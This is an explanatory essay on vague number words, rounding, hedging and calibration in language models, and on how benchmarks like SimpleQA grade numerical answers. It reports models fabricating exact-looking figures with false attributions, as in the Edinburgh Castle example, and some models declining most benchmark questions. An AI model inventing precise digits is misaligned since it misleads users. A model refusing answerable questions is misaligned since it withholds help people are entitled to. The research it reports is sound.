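Égré and Spector (2024) give an example in *Explaining vague language*. Attendance at an event comes in multiples of ten from 0 to 80, and the listener starts by thinking all nine values equally likely. The speaker has ruled out 0 and 80 and strongly favors 40. When the speaker says "around 40", the listener considers it equally likely that this means within 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 of 40. Forty fits all five readings, 30 and 50 fit four, and so on down to 0 and 80, which fit one. These counts add up to 25, so the listener gives 40 a probability of 5/25, or 0.20.

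| Attendance | What the speaker believes | Listener after "between 10 and 70" | Listener after "around 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Each of 30 and 50 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Each of 20 and 60 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Each of 10 and 70 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Each of 0 and 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

To compare the two messages, Égré and Spector use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the speaker gives each value *k* the probability *p*(*k*) and the listener gives it *q*(*k*), the divergence is

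Σ *p*(*k*) × ln(*p*(*k*) / *q*(*k*))

The divergence between the speaker's beliefs and the listener's is zero when the listener ends up believing exactly what the speaker does. It is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40", so "around" does better. Narrowing the interval to "between 30 and 50" doesn't help, because it rules out values that the speaker thinks are possible, which makes the divergence infinite.

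This seems to contradict a result by the economist Barton Lipman, who proved that when speaker and listener share the same goals, a vague language can't do better than the best precise one. Égré and Spector reply that Lipman used a different definition of vagueness, in which a language is vague if a speaker sometimes picks different words for the same observation. By that definition, someone who always says "around 40" given the same evidence is not being vague, even though "around" has no fixed limits.

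The infinite penalty is the weak point for practical purposes, because it treats a 4% chance of being wrong as a total failure. "Almost certainly between 30 and 50" avoids it. If a listener took that to mean a 96% chance shared equally among 30, 40 and 50, with the other 4% spread over the remaining six values, the divergence would be only 0.24. Égré and Spector leave explicit statements of probability out of their comparison because they are cumbersome, and say that a full account should include them but count that against them. But the two extra words are worth adding if the reader has to order the chairs. Égré and colleagues consider "probably between 60 and 80" for the party and note that "probably" is itself vague, so their general point about the value of vague words still holds.

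"Around" also loses to a plain range when the speaker has no best guess. If the speaker thought every value from 10 to 70 equally likely, "between 10 and 70" would match that belief perfectly, while "around 40" would wrongly suggest that 40 was the favorite. The choice of wording therefore depends on what the writer knows about the number:

| What the writer knows about the party | Wording |
|---|---|
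| The exact number | "77 guests" |
| A best guess, but no firm limits | "around 70 guests" |
| Firm limits, but no best guess | "between 40 and 100 guests" |
| A likely range that could be wrong | "probably between 60 and 80 guests" |
| Only a minimum | "at least 40 guests" |

A writer who knows the exact number can still round it. Égré and colleagues mention a teacher with 29 students who says "around 30" because the conversation doesn't call for an exact figure. In writing, though, "29" is just as short, and "around 30" may make the reader think the teacher never counted.

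### How models interpret round and sharp numbers

In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) tested whether models interpret round numbers more loosely than sharp ones such as 51, as people do, an effect called the pragmatic halo. They compared three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with people from an earlier experiment.

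In each scenario, someone has bought a kettle, a watch or a laptop, and tells a friend what it cost. The model then estimates the probability that the item really had a certain price. For each stated price, the researchers took the probability of exactly that price and subtracted the probability of the other prices within three dollars of it. A high result means the model took the speaker literally.

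People were slightly more likely to take a sharp number, such as "$51", literally than a round one, such as "$50". The models showed a large effect in the opposite direction, so they would be more inclined to take "$50" literally. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that $50 is a common price, so it stays plausible even after someone has said "$51".

The models had the relevant knowledge, since their estimates of how likely each price was in general correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But on the main task the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.53. They rose to between 0.56 and 0.60 when the prompt included a worked example of reasoning about the speaker's goals and typical prices. These correlations also cover exaggerations, such as a kettle that "cost $10,000", so they don't show how much of the improvement came from round and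 sharp numbers.

Newer models have since taken the same test. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format and gave them to 50 models. It also repeated 15 of the experiments, including the one on prices, with new human participants. In the price experiment, the average answers of the 30 new participants matched the original ones with an R² of 0.79. R² is the square of the correlation, so 1 is again a perfect match. Gemini 3.1 Pro's R² with the original participants was only 0.39, a correlation of about 0.62. That is higher than the 2024 models had without help, but the comparison is rough because the scoring differed.

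Wu and colleagues illustrate how people and models differ with the example of a man called Fred, who says that a new laptop cost $51. People put only about 19% probability on $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,001. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% on it. Claude Opus 4.7 put 90% to 95% on it in half of its runs and rated all ten prices equally in the other half.

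This example is weak evidence about rounding. Hardly any new laptops cost $51, so the participants probably suspected a joke or a slip, and Wu and colleagues chose it because the models disagreed with people so strongly. Taking a sharp number literally is also normally correct under Krifka's account of number words. Wu and colleagues don't report separate results for round and sharp numbers, so it is not clear whether newer models still reverse the human pattern.

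Other evidence suggests that models pick up some of what precision conveys. Mühlenbernd gave the bicycle scenario and others like it to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every effect found in the human experiment, all three models' ratings of the speakers shifted in the same direction as people's. The size of the shift was often wrong, and Gemini exaggerated the most. But this test compared "$500" with "about $500", so the models could rely on the word "about", whereas the test by Tsvilodub and colleagues required models to infer precision from the number alone.

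### How models write numbers

All these experiments tested how models interpret other people's numbers. A model that misreads "$50" as exact could still round sensibly in its own answers, because it has seen many examples of people doing so, and one that interprets numbers as people do could still invent digits.

A model that mistakes a rounded number for an exact one can carry the error into its calculations. Suppose an article says that 500 people attended a rally and the police arrested 62 of them. The model may write that the police arrested 12.4% of those present. If the crowd could have been anywhere from 450 to 550, the true share is between 11% and 14%, so the article supports nothing more precise than "about one in eight".

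Studies of numbers that models generate themselves have mixed results. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to divide the savings of 1,000 fictional clients among investment products. Without web search, 89% to 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o.

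Rounding is reasonable here, since nobody can know that a client should hold 23% in bonds rather than 25%. The drop in rounding after a web search is harder to interpret, because the search results may have justified finer figures or only made them seem more appropriate. Ross and Lo did not check which percentages were justified.

Instruction-tuned models tend to avoid round numbers when someone asks them to pick a number. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models that have had only pretraining choose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, multiples of 10 came up at 6% of the chance rate in the range up to 30 and never in the range up to 100. Round numbers may not seem random enough, which is also why many people avoid them.

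So a model may produce round numbers often in one task and rarely in another, and neither pattern shows how it reports a fact. To test that, a researcher would need to give models figures of known accuracy and check the digits in their answers. With the festival's ticket sales and the estimate for young children, for example, the researcher could count how often a model wrote "about 14,000" and how often "14,347".

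## Expressing uncertainty without useless caveats

A writer can express doubt about a number by rounding it, as in "about 14,000." Most sentences have no number to round, so the writer has to add words. A claim that has exceptions needs a caveat that names them, while a claim that the writer isn't sure is true needs a hedge that shows how unsure the writer is.

Confusing uncertainty about a rule with exceptions to it misleads the reader. "Shops in Germany close on Sundays" is a good rule, but some shops, such as those in large railway stations, are exempt. A model that writes "Shops in Germany probably close on Sundays" sounds unsure of the law, and a traveller who needs milk still won't know to try the station.

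Failing to flag real doubt is more dangerous than adding a useless caveat. Suppose a model is unsure whether a village bakery opens at seven and writes, "The bakery opens at seven, though hours may vary on public holidays." The caveat is true, but it implies that seven is reliable on other days. "I think it opens at seven, but check before you go" would show the reader that the hour itself is in doubt.

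People who measure hedging also sometimes group exceptions with uncertainty. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes instructions for an automated judge to count "with the exception of" as hedging, along with statements of uncertainty. That may be reasonable for checking whether a model commits to a position. But a developer who used such a count to discourage hedging would also discourage the sentence about railway stations.

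Different kinds of uncertainty call for different responses from the user. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) contrasts "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". The user should clarify the question after the first and look for the answer elsewhere after the second. "I'm not sure" could mean either, so it doesn't help the user decide what to do.

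### Calibrated on average, wrong in each sentence

A speaker is calibrated if P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*. If "probably" means a 70% chance, then about seven in ten of the claims a calibrated speaker marks "probably" are true.

Suppose a model puts "probably" in front of each of these ten claims. Someone then asks it each question ten more times and counts how often it gives the same answer. The counts are hypothetical.

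| "Probably, ..." | True? | Same answer, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | 10 |
| Water contains hydrogen | Yes | 10 |
| Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* | Yes | 10 |
| Jupiter is larger than Mars | Yes | 10 |
| The Danube flows into the Black Sea | Yes | 10 |
| Mozart composed *The Magic Flute* | Yes | 10 |
| Clara Schumann died in 1896 | Yes | 3 |
| Fanny Mendelssohn died in 1849 | No (1847) | 2 |
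| Edvard Grieg died in 1908 | No (1907) | 3 |
| Emmanuel Chabrier died in 1895 | No (1894) | 2 |

Suppose a model puts "probably" before each of ten claims, meaning it is 70% confident in each, and seven of them are true. The model is perfectly calibrated on these claims, but every hedge is wrong. The first six claims, including one about Paris, need no hedge. The last four, including one about Grieg, are guesses that need a much weaker word than "probably". Calibration is measured across the whole group, so too much doubt about Paris can offset too little doubt about Grieg.

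The table lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with a score called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and the ten uses of "probably" score 0.5, the same as chance.

In the studies that Yona, Geva and Matias reviewed, models' confidence signals mostly had an AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. That is too low for a model to avoid errors just by declining to answer. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25% of its answers wrong, and to bring that down to 5% it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They conclude that models should usually give the doubtful answers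 and hedge them. If a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of each of a hundred answers, withholding them all loses about sixty correct ones.

### Four tests for a caveat

A caveat is worth keeping if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does it name a particular exception or condition?
2. Could it change what the reader believes or does?
3. Is it next to the claim that it limits?
4. Would it look out of place in an answer about something else?

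"Results may vary" at the end of a bread recipe fails all four tests, while "The dough should double in an hour, or about two in a cold kitchen" passes them. The fourth test is the quickest to apply, because a caveat that would fit equally well under a recipe, a tax question and a poem doesn't limit any particular claim.

A good hedge applies to one claim and gives the reason for the doubt if there is one. Similarly, the grading instructions in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) penalize formulaic hedging and favor uncertainty expressed throughout the answer over a disclaimer at the beginning or end.

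Here is an overhedged answer to someone who has asked when to plant tomatoes outside:

> Tomatoes may generally be sensitive to cold, although individual results can vary. You might want to consider waiting until the risk of frost has potentially passed, which could depend on a number of factors. It may be best to consult a local gardening expert.

A better version is:

> Frost kills tomato plants, so it's best to wait until after the last frost in your area. Published frost dates are averages, so it helps to keep a sheet ready to cover the plants for another couple of weeks.

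The first version casts doubt on facts that no gardener disputes and leaves out the one complication that could kill the plants. The second has a single caveat, which the reader can act on.

The next answer is overconfident. A user has described a brooch with a zigzag pattern and the stamp "925".

> Your brooch is sterling silver. It dates from 1932 and is worth £150.

A better version is:

> The 925 stamp is the standard mark for sterling silver. The zigzag pattern suggests the 1920s or 1930s, but jewellers still copy that style, so the brooch could be much newer. I can't estimate a price without knowing the maker and the condition. An auction house may be able to value it from photographs.

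The rewrite states the stamp's meaning plainly because the model has no reason to doubt it. It marks the date as uncertain and gives the reason. It gives no price because nothing in the description supports one.

A blanket instruction to hedge is a poor way to get answers like this. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested a rule that a legal department might write, which told models to use words such as "may" and "might" instead of stating facts directly. Such a rule forbids even "Frost kills tomato plants." Measured response quality fell by about 26% on both a Llama and a Qwen model. The paper attributes this drop to training that ties the models' factual knowledge to an assertive style.

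### Saying something less specific

A writer who is unsure of a detail can often leave it out. Asking a model the same question several times can reveal which details are uncertain. If it gives 1893, 1892 and 1895 as the year a museum opened, "in the 1890s" fits every answer and needs no hedge.

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) describes a method that samples several answers to a question and then has a model state what they have in common. When asked for the birth date of a man called Mark Bils, ChatGPT gave answers that included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right, so the method answers "1958". If the sampled answers share nothing meaningful, it answers "I don't know".

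The test used about 12,000 questions, each with a list of correct answers from fine to coarse, such as "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England" for a birthplace. An answer counted as accurate if it matched any level. A separate informativeness score gave the finest answer 1 and the *i*-th level exp(−λ(*i* − 1)), where a larger λ penalizes vagueness more.

With ordinary decoding, 50% of the answers from Google's PaLM 2-M were wrong. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer cut errors to between 35% and 37% but left about 20% of the questions unanswered. Combining several answers cut errors by about as much and left only 7% unanswered. About 20% of the combined answers were correct but coarse, compared with 5% for the other methods.

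Some of this success may be luck, because coarse answers are easier to guess. As the paper points out, a model could answer "Russia" merely because a person's name sounds Russian. The reader would still get a true answer, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about the person.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, added a way to choose how specific an answer should be. Their method needs a set of questions with known answers and a procedure that makes any answer progressively less specific, ending with no claim at all. For "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?", the answers might go from a named farm to Hodgenville, then Kentucky, then the United States.

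Suppose someone has 99 such questions and wants new answers to be correct at least 90% of the time. For each question, they find how much less specific the answer must be before it is correct and stays correct if made less specific still. They sort these 99 amounts and make every new answer less specific by the 90th smallest. If the new question resembles the old ones, the amount it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that it is no larger than the amount they used is at least 90%. With *n* questions and a permitted error rate of α, the method uses the amount at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

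Mohri and Hashimoto made GPT-4's answers less specific by deleting the least certain claims. The share of fully correct outputs rose from 30% to 80% on a test of biographies and from 78% to 93% on a set of search questions, and most of the original claims remained. But the guarantee holds only on average over questions like those in the original set, so any one answer may still be wrong. The guarantee may also fail if users ask harder questions.

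Deleting a doubtful claim also removes whatever part of it was right. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) replaced doubtful claims with vaguer ones. Their system splits an answer into single, checkable claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. If a claim's rating is below a chosen threshold, the system generates a series of vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold.

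One measure of a claim's information is how far it narrows the possibilities. If *E* is the number of people in a database and *E*ᶜ is the number who fit the description, the information is 1 − log *E*ᶜ / log *E*. "Born in London" fits about 20,000 of 12.4 million people and scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits about 135,000 and scores 0.28, so naming the country instead of the city loses a little over a quarter of the information.

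On two benchmarks and five models, including GPT-5.2, making claims vaguer led to fewer errors than deleting them when both methods kept the same amount of information. Averaged over the possible thresholds, the error rate was 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on a mixed set of topics. Human and model judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though the strength of that preference depended on the model.

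Removing a few words can make a false claim true without adding a caveat. In a 2023 demonstration, Google's chatbot Bard wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures came nearly two decades earlier. Goren and colleagues note that "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and still informative.

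A claim can become too vague to be useful. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) trained a model to rewrite claims to a requested level of confidence. It kept the founding date of the United States unchanged and sensibly reduced "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to the year. Asked for higher confidence, it gave the uninformative claim that Díaz "was born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

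Jiang and colleagues prefer vaguer claims to hedges because readers may not know what a hedge means. "In the 1890s" has a clear meaning, but "probably in 1893" leaves the reader to guess how probable. However, someone searching old newspapers for the museum's opening would want to know which year to try first. "In the 1890s, probably 1893" adds only two words and is useful to both kinds of reader.

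### Whether models' wording matches their confidence

Hedges can only help if they appear where the model is unsure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to check. They call an answer faithful if each claim sounds as certain as the model is. To estimate a model's confidence in a claim, they ask the question 20 more times and take the share of answers that don't contradict it. Another model rates how decisive the claim sounds, from 0 to 1. For an answer with *N* claims, the score is

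1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

The ten claims marked "probably" show how this differs from calibration. If "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.7, the gap is 0.3 for each of the six familiar facts and 0.4 or 0.5 for each of the four guesses. The gaps average 0.36, so the score is 0.64. Stating the six facts without a hedge and marking the guesses as 25% likely would raise the score to 0.98.

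The researchers compared models using a score that gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they stated nearly everything without hedging. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores a little, to 0.70 at best, but many of the hedges were on answers that the models gave consistently.

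*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 16 models on ten question sets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts. Techniques for making confidence match accuracy could make the wording less faithful. Two of the three tested lowered scores from above 0.5 to below 0.3.

Liu and colleagues had a model write prompts instructing other models to reflect on their confidence and express it in their answers. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

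These scores assume that models use hedges as people do. A model might use "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, and a reader could learn to interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they calculated a model's average confidence in the sentences containing that phrase.

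The phrases meant nearly the same thing. A model's confidence in its answers often ranged from 0 to 1, but its average confidence was similar across phrases. These averages also shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, the average for a phrase predicted the model's confidence to within 0.11 on similar questions but only to within 0.26 on a different kind of task.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but shouldn't rely much on the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

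In those experiments, the prompt asked for hedges. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined how five open-weight models hedge without being asked. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so someone who checked only the hedged answers would have missed them. As a predictor of error, hedging had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. That study's prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

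The models were also poor at naming a missing condition. The researchers removed the subject from 142 questions, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. They mentioned the missing context or stated their assumption in only 5.7% of the remaining answers. "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" would have been more useful than "probably Apache", because the user could see whether the assumption was right.

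A faithful answer may still state an error without a hedge, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. Yona, Geva and Matias call these errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can remove them. A faithful hedge is still useful to a reader, because it means that the model might well answer differently next time.

### How readers respond to hedges

Readers disagree widely about what hedges mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also take "possible" to mean a higher chance when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. A number avoids some of this confusion, but a figure like "65%" may be falsely precise.

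Hedging can protect a speaker's reputation. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which confident speakers were more persuasive at first but lost credibility when they proved wrong, while speakers who had hedged retained more trust. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites more recent experiments with AI in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved users' trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

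The benefit of hedging depends on how reliably the hedges mark claims that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI partner's contributions turn by turn. When hedges appeared on exactly the turns that were wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed.

No deployed system can place its hedges that precisely. In another condition, the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 29 of its 42 hedges fell on errors. Acceptance of those errors dropped by about 16 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while acceptance of the 13 correct turns it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. Someone who judged all 42 turns would therefore accept about five fewer errors and about five fewer correct statements. Hedges like these are worth having only where believing an error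 does more harm than doubting a correct statement.

How a system displays uncertainty can also change whether people check its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment comparing uncertainty signals on individual words, on the relations between things in the answer, and on the answer as a whole. Signals on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting errors. Signals on relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Detailed signals can apparently make an answer look already checked.

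Developers have a commercial reason to avoid hedging, since users may prefer decisive answers and see constant doubt as incompetence. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code without interrupting the rest of the answer. The experiments on misplaced hedges support using few of them, but also suggest that flags alone won't make people check. A model can at least make checking easier by saying where to look, as in "I'm not sure of the year, but the museum's website should have it".

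## Grading short and numerical answers

A model that says a museum opened "in the 1890s, probably 1893" helps the reader but may get no credit for that on a test. Tests of factual knowledge usually pair each short question with one reference answer, and an automated grader compares the model's response with it. If the only grades are right and wrong, a model that says "I don't know" gets the same grade as one that invents a date. Many tests therefore have a third grade for responses that don't attempt an answer.

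### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A ChatGPT model compares each response with a reference answer. The model marks a response correct if it contains the whole reference answer without contradicting it, and incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, even if that part is hedged. A response that leaves out some or all of the reference answer without contradicting it counts as not attempted.

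*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, presents a revised set of 1,000 questions and explains its new grading instructions in detail. The original and new instructions both use a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the reference answer is "Malia and Sasha".

| Response | 2024 grade | 2025 grade |
|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, but the model isn't sure | Correct | Correct |
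| Possibly James, but the user should check | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Three possible pairs of names, with no choice between them | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Malia | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but the model isn't sure about the other | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Admitting that an answer is incomplete can keep it from being marked incorrect, as the last two rows show. But once a response includes a final answer, hedging doesn't change the grade. "In the 1890s, probably 1893" would be correct if the museum opened in 1893 and incorrect if it opened in 1892, although "in the 1890s" is true either way. "In the 1890s" alone would count as not attempted. A test that accepts several levels of detail, like the one Yona, Aharoni and Geva built, would give that answer some credit.

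Sadi and colleagues found that hedged answers are more likely to be wrong, so a grader that ignores hedges loses information. The best argument for ignoring them is that a model could otherwise escape every penalty by putting "possibly" in front of everything. A grader could avoid both problems by recording the hedge separately from the answer.

The automated grader also makes mistakes. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two of the grades. But when they had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, and 15 of those 56 were right. When most answers are correct, even a grader that is nearly always right can cause a large share of the apparent errors.

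### How close a number has to be

For numerical questions, SimpleQA's instructions require an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. In one example, the question is how many citations a famous paper has, and the reference answer is "120k". The grader should accept 115k and 124k, which both round to 120k, and reject 113k and 100k. The instructions count "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as not attempted because they neither confirm nor contradict the reference answer.

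Under this rule, the tolerance depends on how many digits the reference happens to include. A reference of 120k allows an error of about 4%, while a reference of 8,282 requires an exact match, so a sensible answer of "about 8,300" would fail. The instructions also contradict the rule, since they have the grader accept 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres.

Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with a range written into each reference answer. They chose the width of each range mainly by the size of the number.

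| Kind of number | Tolerance | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | Exact match | 89 |
| Medium quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Large quantities, generally over 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and faulty entries | No range | 16 |

Some questions clearly need a range. The longitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, depends on which part of the city someone measures, so the benchmark accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the 1,073 questions then in the set. Because the model attempted nearly every question, the increase corresponds to roughly 20 more correct answers, or about a tenth of the numerical ones.

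The size of a reference number is only a rough guide to the right tolerance, because it doesn't show how precise the number is. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the reference is 200. A model answered three stars a minute, or 180 an hour. Both figures look like roundings of the same rate. The 2024 rule would accept 180 if the zeros in 200 are only placeholders, but a 1% tolerance would accept only 198 to 202.

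### The Edinburgh Castle answer

Another question was about "the exact number of visitors" to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer was 2,111,578. A model gave 2,111,532, called it the exact number, and attributed it to official figures from the Association of Leading Visitor Attractions. The original grader marked this incorrect. With a 5% tolerance, which accepts answers from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, it was counted as correct.

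The answer is off by 46 visitors, or about 0.002%. If the test is meant to measure whether the model knows how popular the castle is, the new grade is fairer than the old one, which treated this answer the same as a wild guess. The range also avoids unfairly failing a model for saying "about 2.1 million".

But the question called for an exact number, and the model's answer was presented as exact. If the reference is right, the last digits are false precision, and someone who copied the sentence would be citing the association for a figure it didn't publish. The range would even accept 2,006,000, which is wrong by more than 100,000 people. Because "about 2.1 million" and "exactly 2,111,532" get the same grade, the score can't show which models make up digits.

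The 2025 instructions also tell the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference, so the grader doesn't check the attribution. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter version of the SimpleQA prompt, in which an answer that adds a false claim counts as incorrect. That could catch a false attribution, but only if the grader can find out who published what.

SimpleQA's rule rounds the answer to the precision of the reference. A grader can catch the invented digits by also rounding the reference to the precision of the answer. For the castle, "2.1 million" and "2.11 million" both pass, because the reference figure of 2,111,578 rounds to each of them. But 2,111,532 fails, because an answer given to the last digit has to match the reference exactly.

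As in the earlier example of Messi's goals, this check accepts an answer of 100 when the true figure is 101, but not the reverse. It needs a minimum number of digits, or "2 million" would pass where the user needs more detail. It also works only when the sources agree on the digits, so it would be a bad way to grade the longitude of Lilongwe.

### Combining the grades into one score

SimpleQA reports an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of attempted questions that it got right. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *n* questions not attempted, this works out as

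*F* = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

Results published by Haas and colleagues in 2025 show how much the choice of score matters. The table gives their percentages for two models as counts out of 1,000 questions.

| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 192 | 344 |
| Incorrect | 163 | 626 |
| Not attempted | 645 | 30 |
| Correct, as a share of attempts | 54.1% | 35.5% |
| F-score | 28.3 | 34.9 |

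GPT-4o has the higher F-score even though it was wrong nearly four times as often. It also gave 152 more correct answers, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative score that makes this explicit, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −*p* for an incorrect answer. For these two models, the scores are equal when

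192 − 163*p* = 344 − 626*p*

which gives *p* ≈ 0.33. If a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good, Claude Opus 4 comes out ahead. In medicine or law, the harm is surely greater than that. In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4o is the better teammate.

The F-score also rewards some guesses that are very unlikely to be right. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing always helps the score when a model is at least 50% sure, but the formula sets a lower threshold, half the model's current F-score. For Claude Opus 4, that is about 14%. If the model had guessed on all 645 remaining questions and got a fifth of them right, its F-score would have risen from 28.3 to 32.1, with 516 more wrong answers.

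These models are now old, and newer ones score much higher. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer results are hard to compare with the 2025 table because testers have changed the procedure. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports plain accuracy, and since August 2026 Epoch AI has told models in its prompt that the test is "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong.

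Epoch AI made the change because some models were much less willing to answer than others. Without the new instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the instruction, the average refusal rate across the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores compare what models know more accurately, but they no longer show whether a model would admit ignorance to an ordinary user.

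Other testers score accuracy and avoidance of hallucination separately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that includes both scores from a factual test of 3,000 questions, with accuracy weighted at 10% and avoidance of hallucination at 5%. Publishing both figures is more useful than publishing any single score, because readers can apply their own penalty for errors.

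Some current tests still have no third grade for refusals. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked models for official statistics, told them to reply with only the answer, and marked refusals incorrect. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored 28% or 29% on Nigerian statistics in English, compared with 66% to 79% on the same questions about Britain and the United States. The test shows a large gap in knowledge, but a model that declined every question about Nigeria would have scored lower than one that made up every figure and got a few right.

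### Tolerance rules in 2026

Benchmarks still have no standard tolerance for numerical error. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, accepts only the exact value unless a question states otherwise, so 0.12 is wrong if the answer is 0.125. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) also requires an exact match by default, so 543.1 million is wrong if the answer is 543 million. It reports accuracy at several wider tolerances too, and 543.1 million is correct at 0.1%.

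Among the looser benchmarks, *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) accepts numerical answers within 5% of the correct value for questions about tables of data. Its grader can also mark an answer partially correct, but the published accuracy counts only fully correct ones. NaijaFacts sets no percentage and tells its judge to accept numbers that are "the same or very close", such as 89% for 88.9%. These instructions don't make clear whether 87% would pass, and the judge may not be consistent about it.

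A better approach is to work out how much a competent person's answer could vary. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) sets the relative tolerance at

*r* = max(0.01, 0.001 × *κ*)

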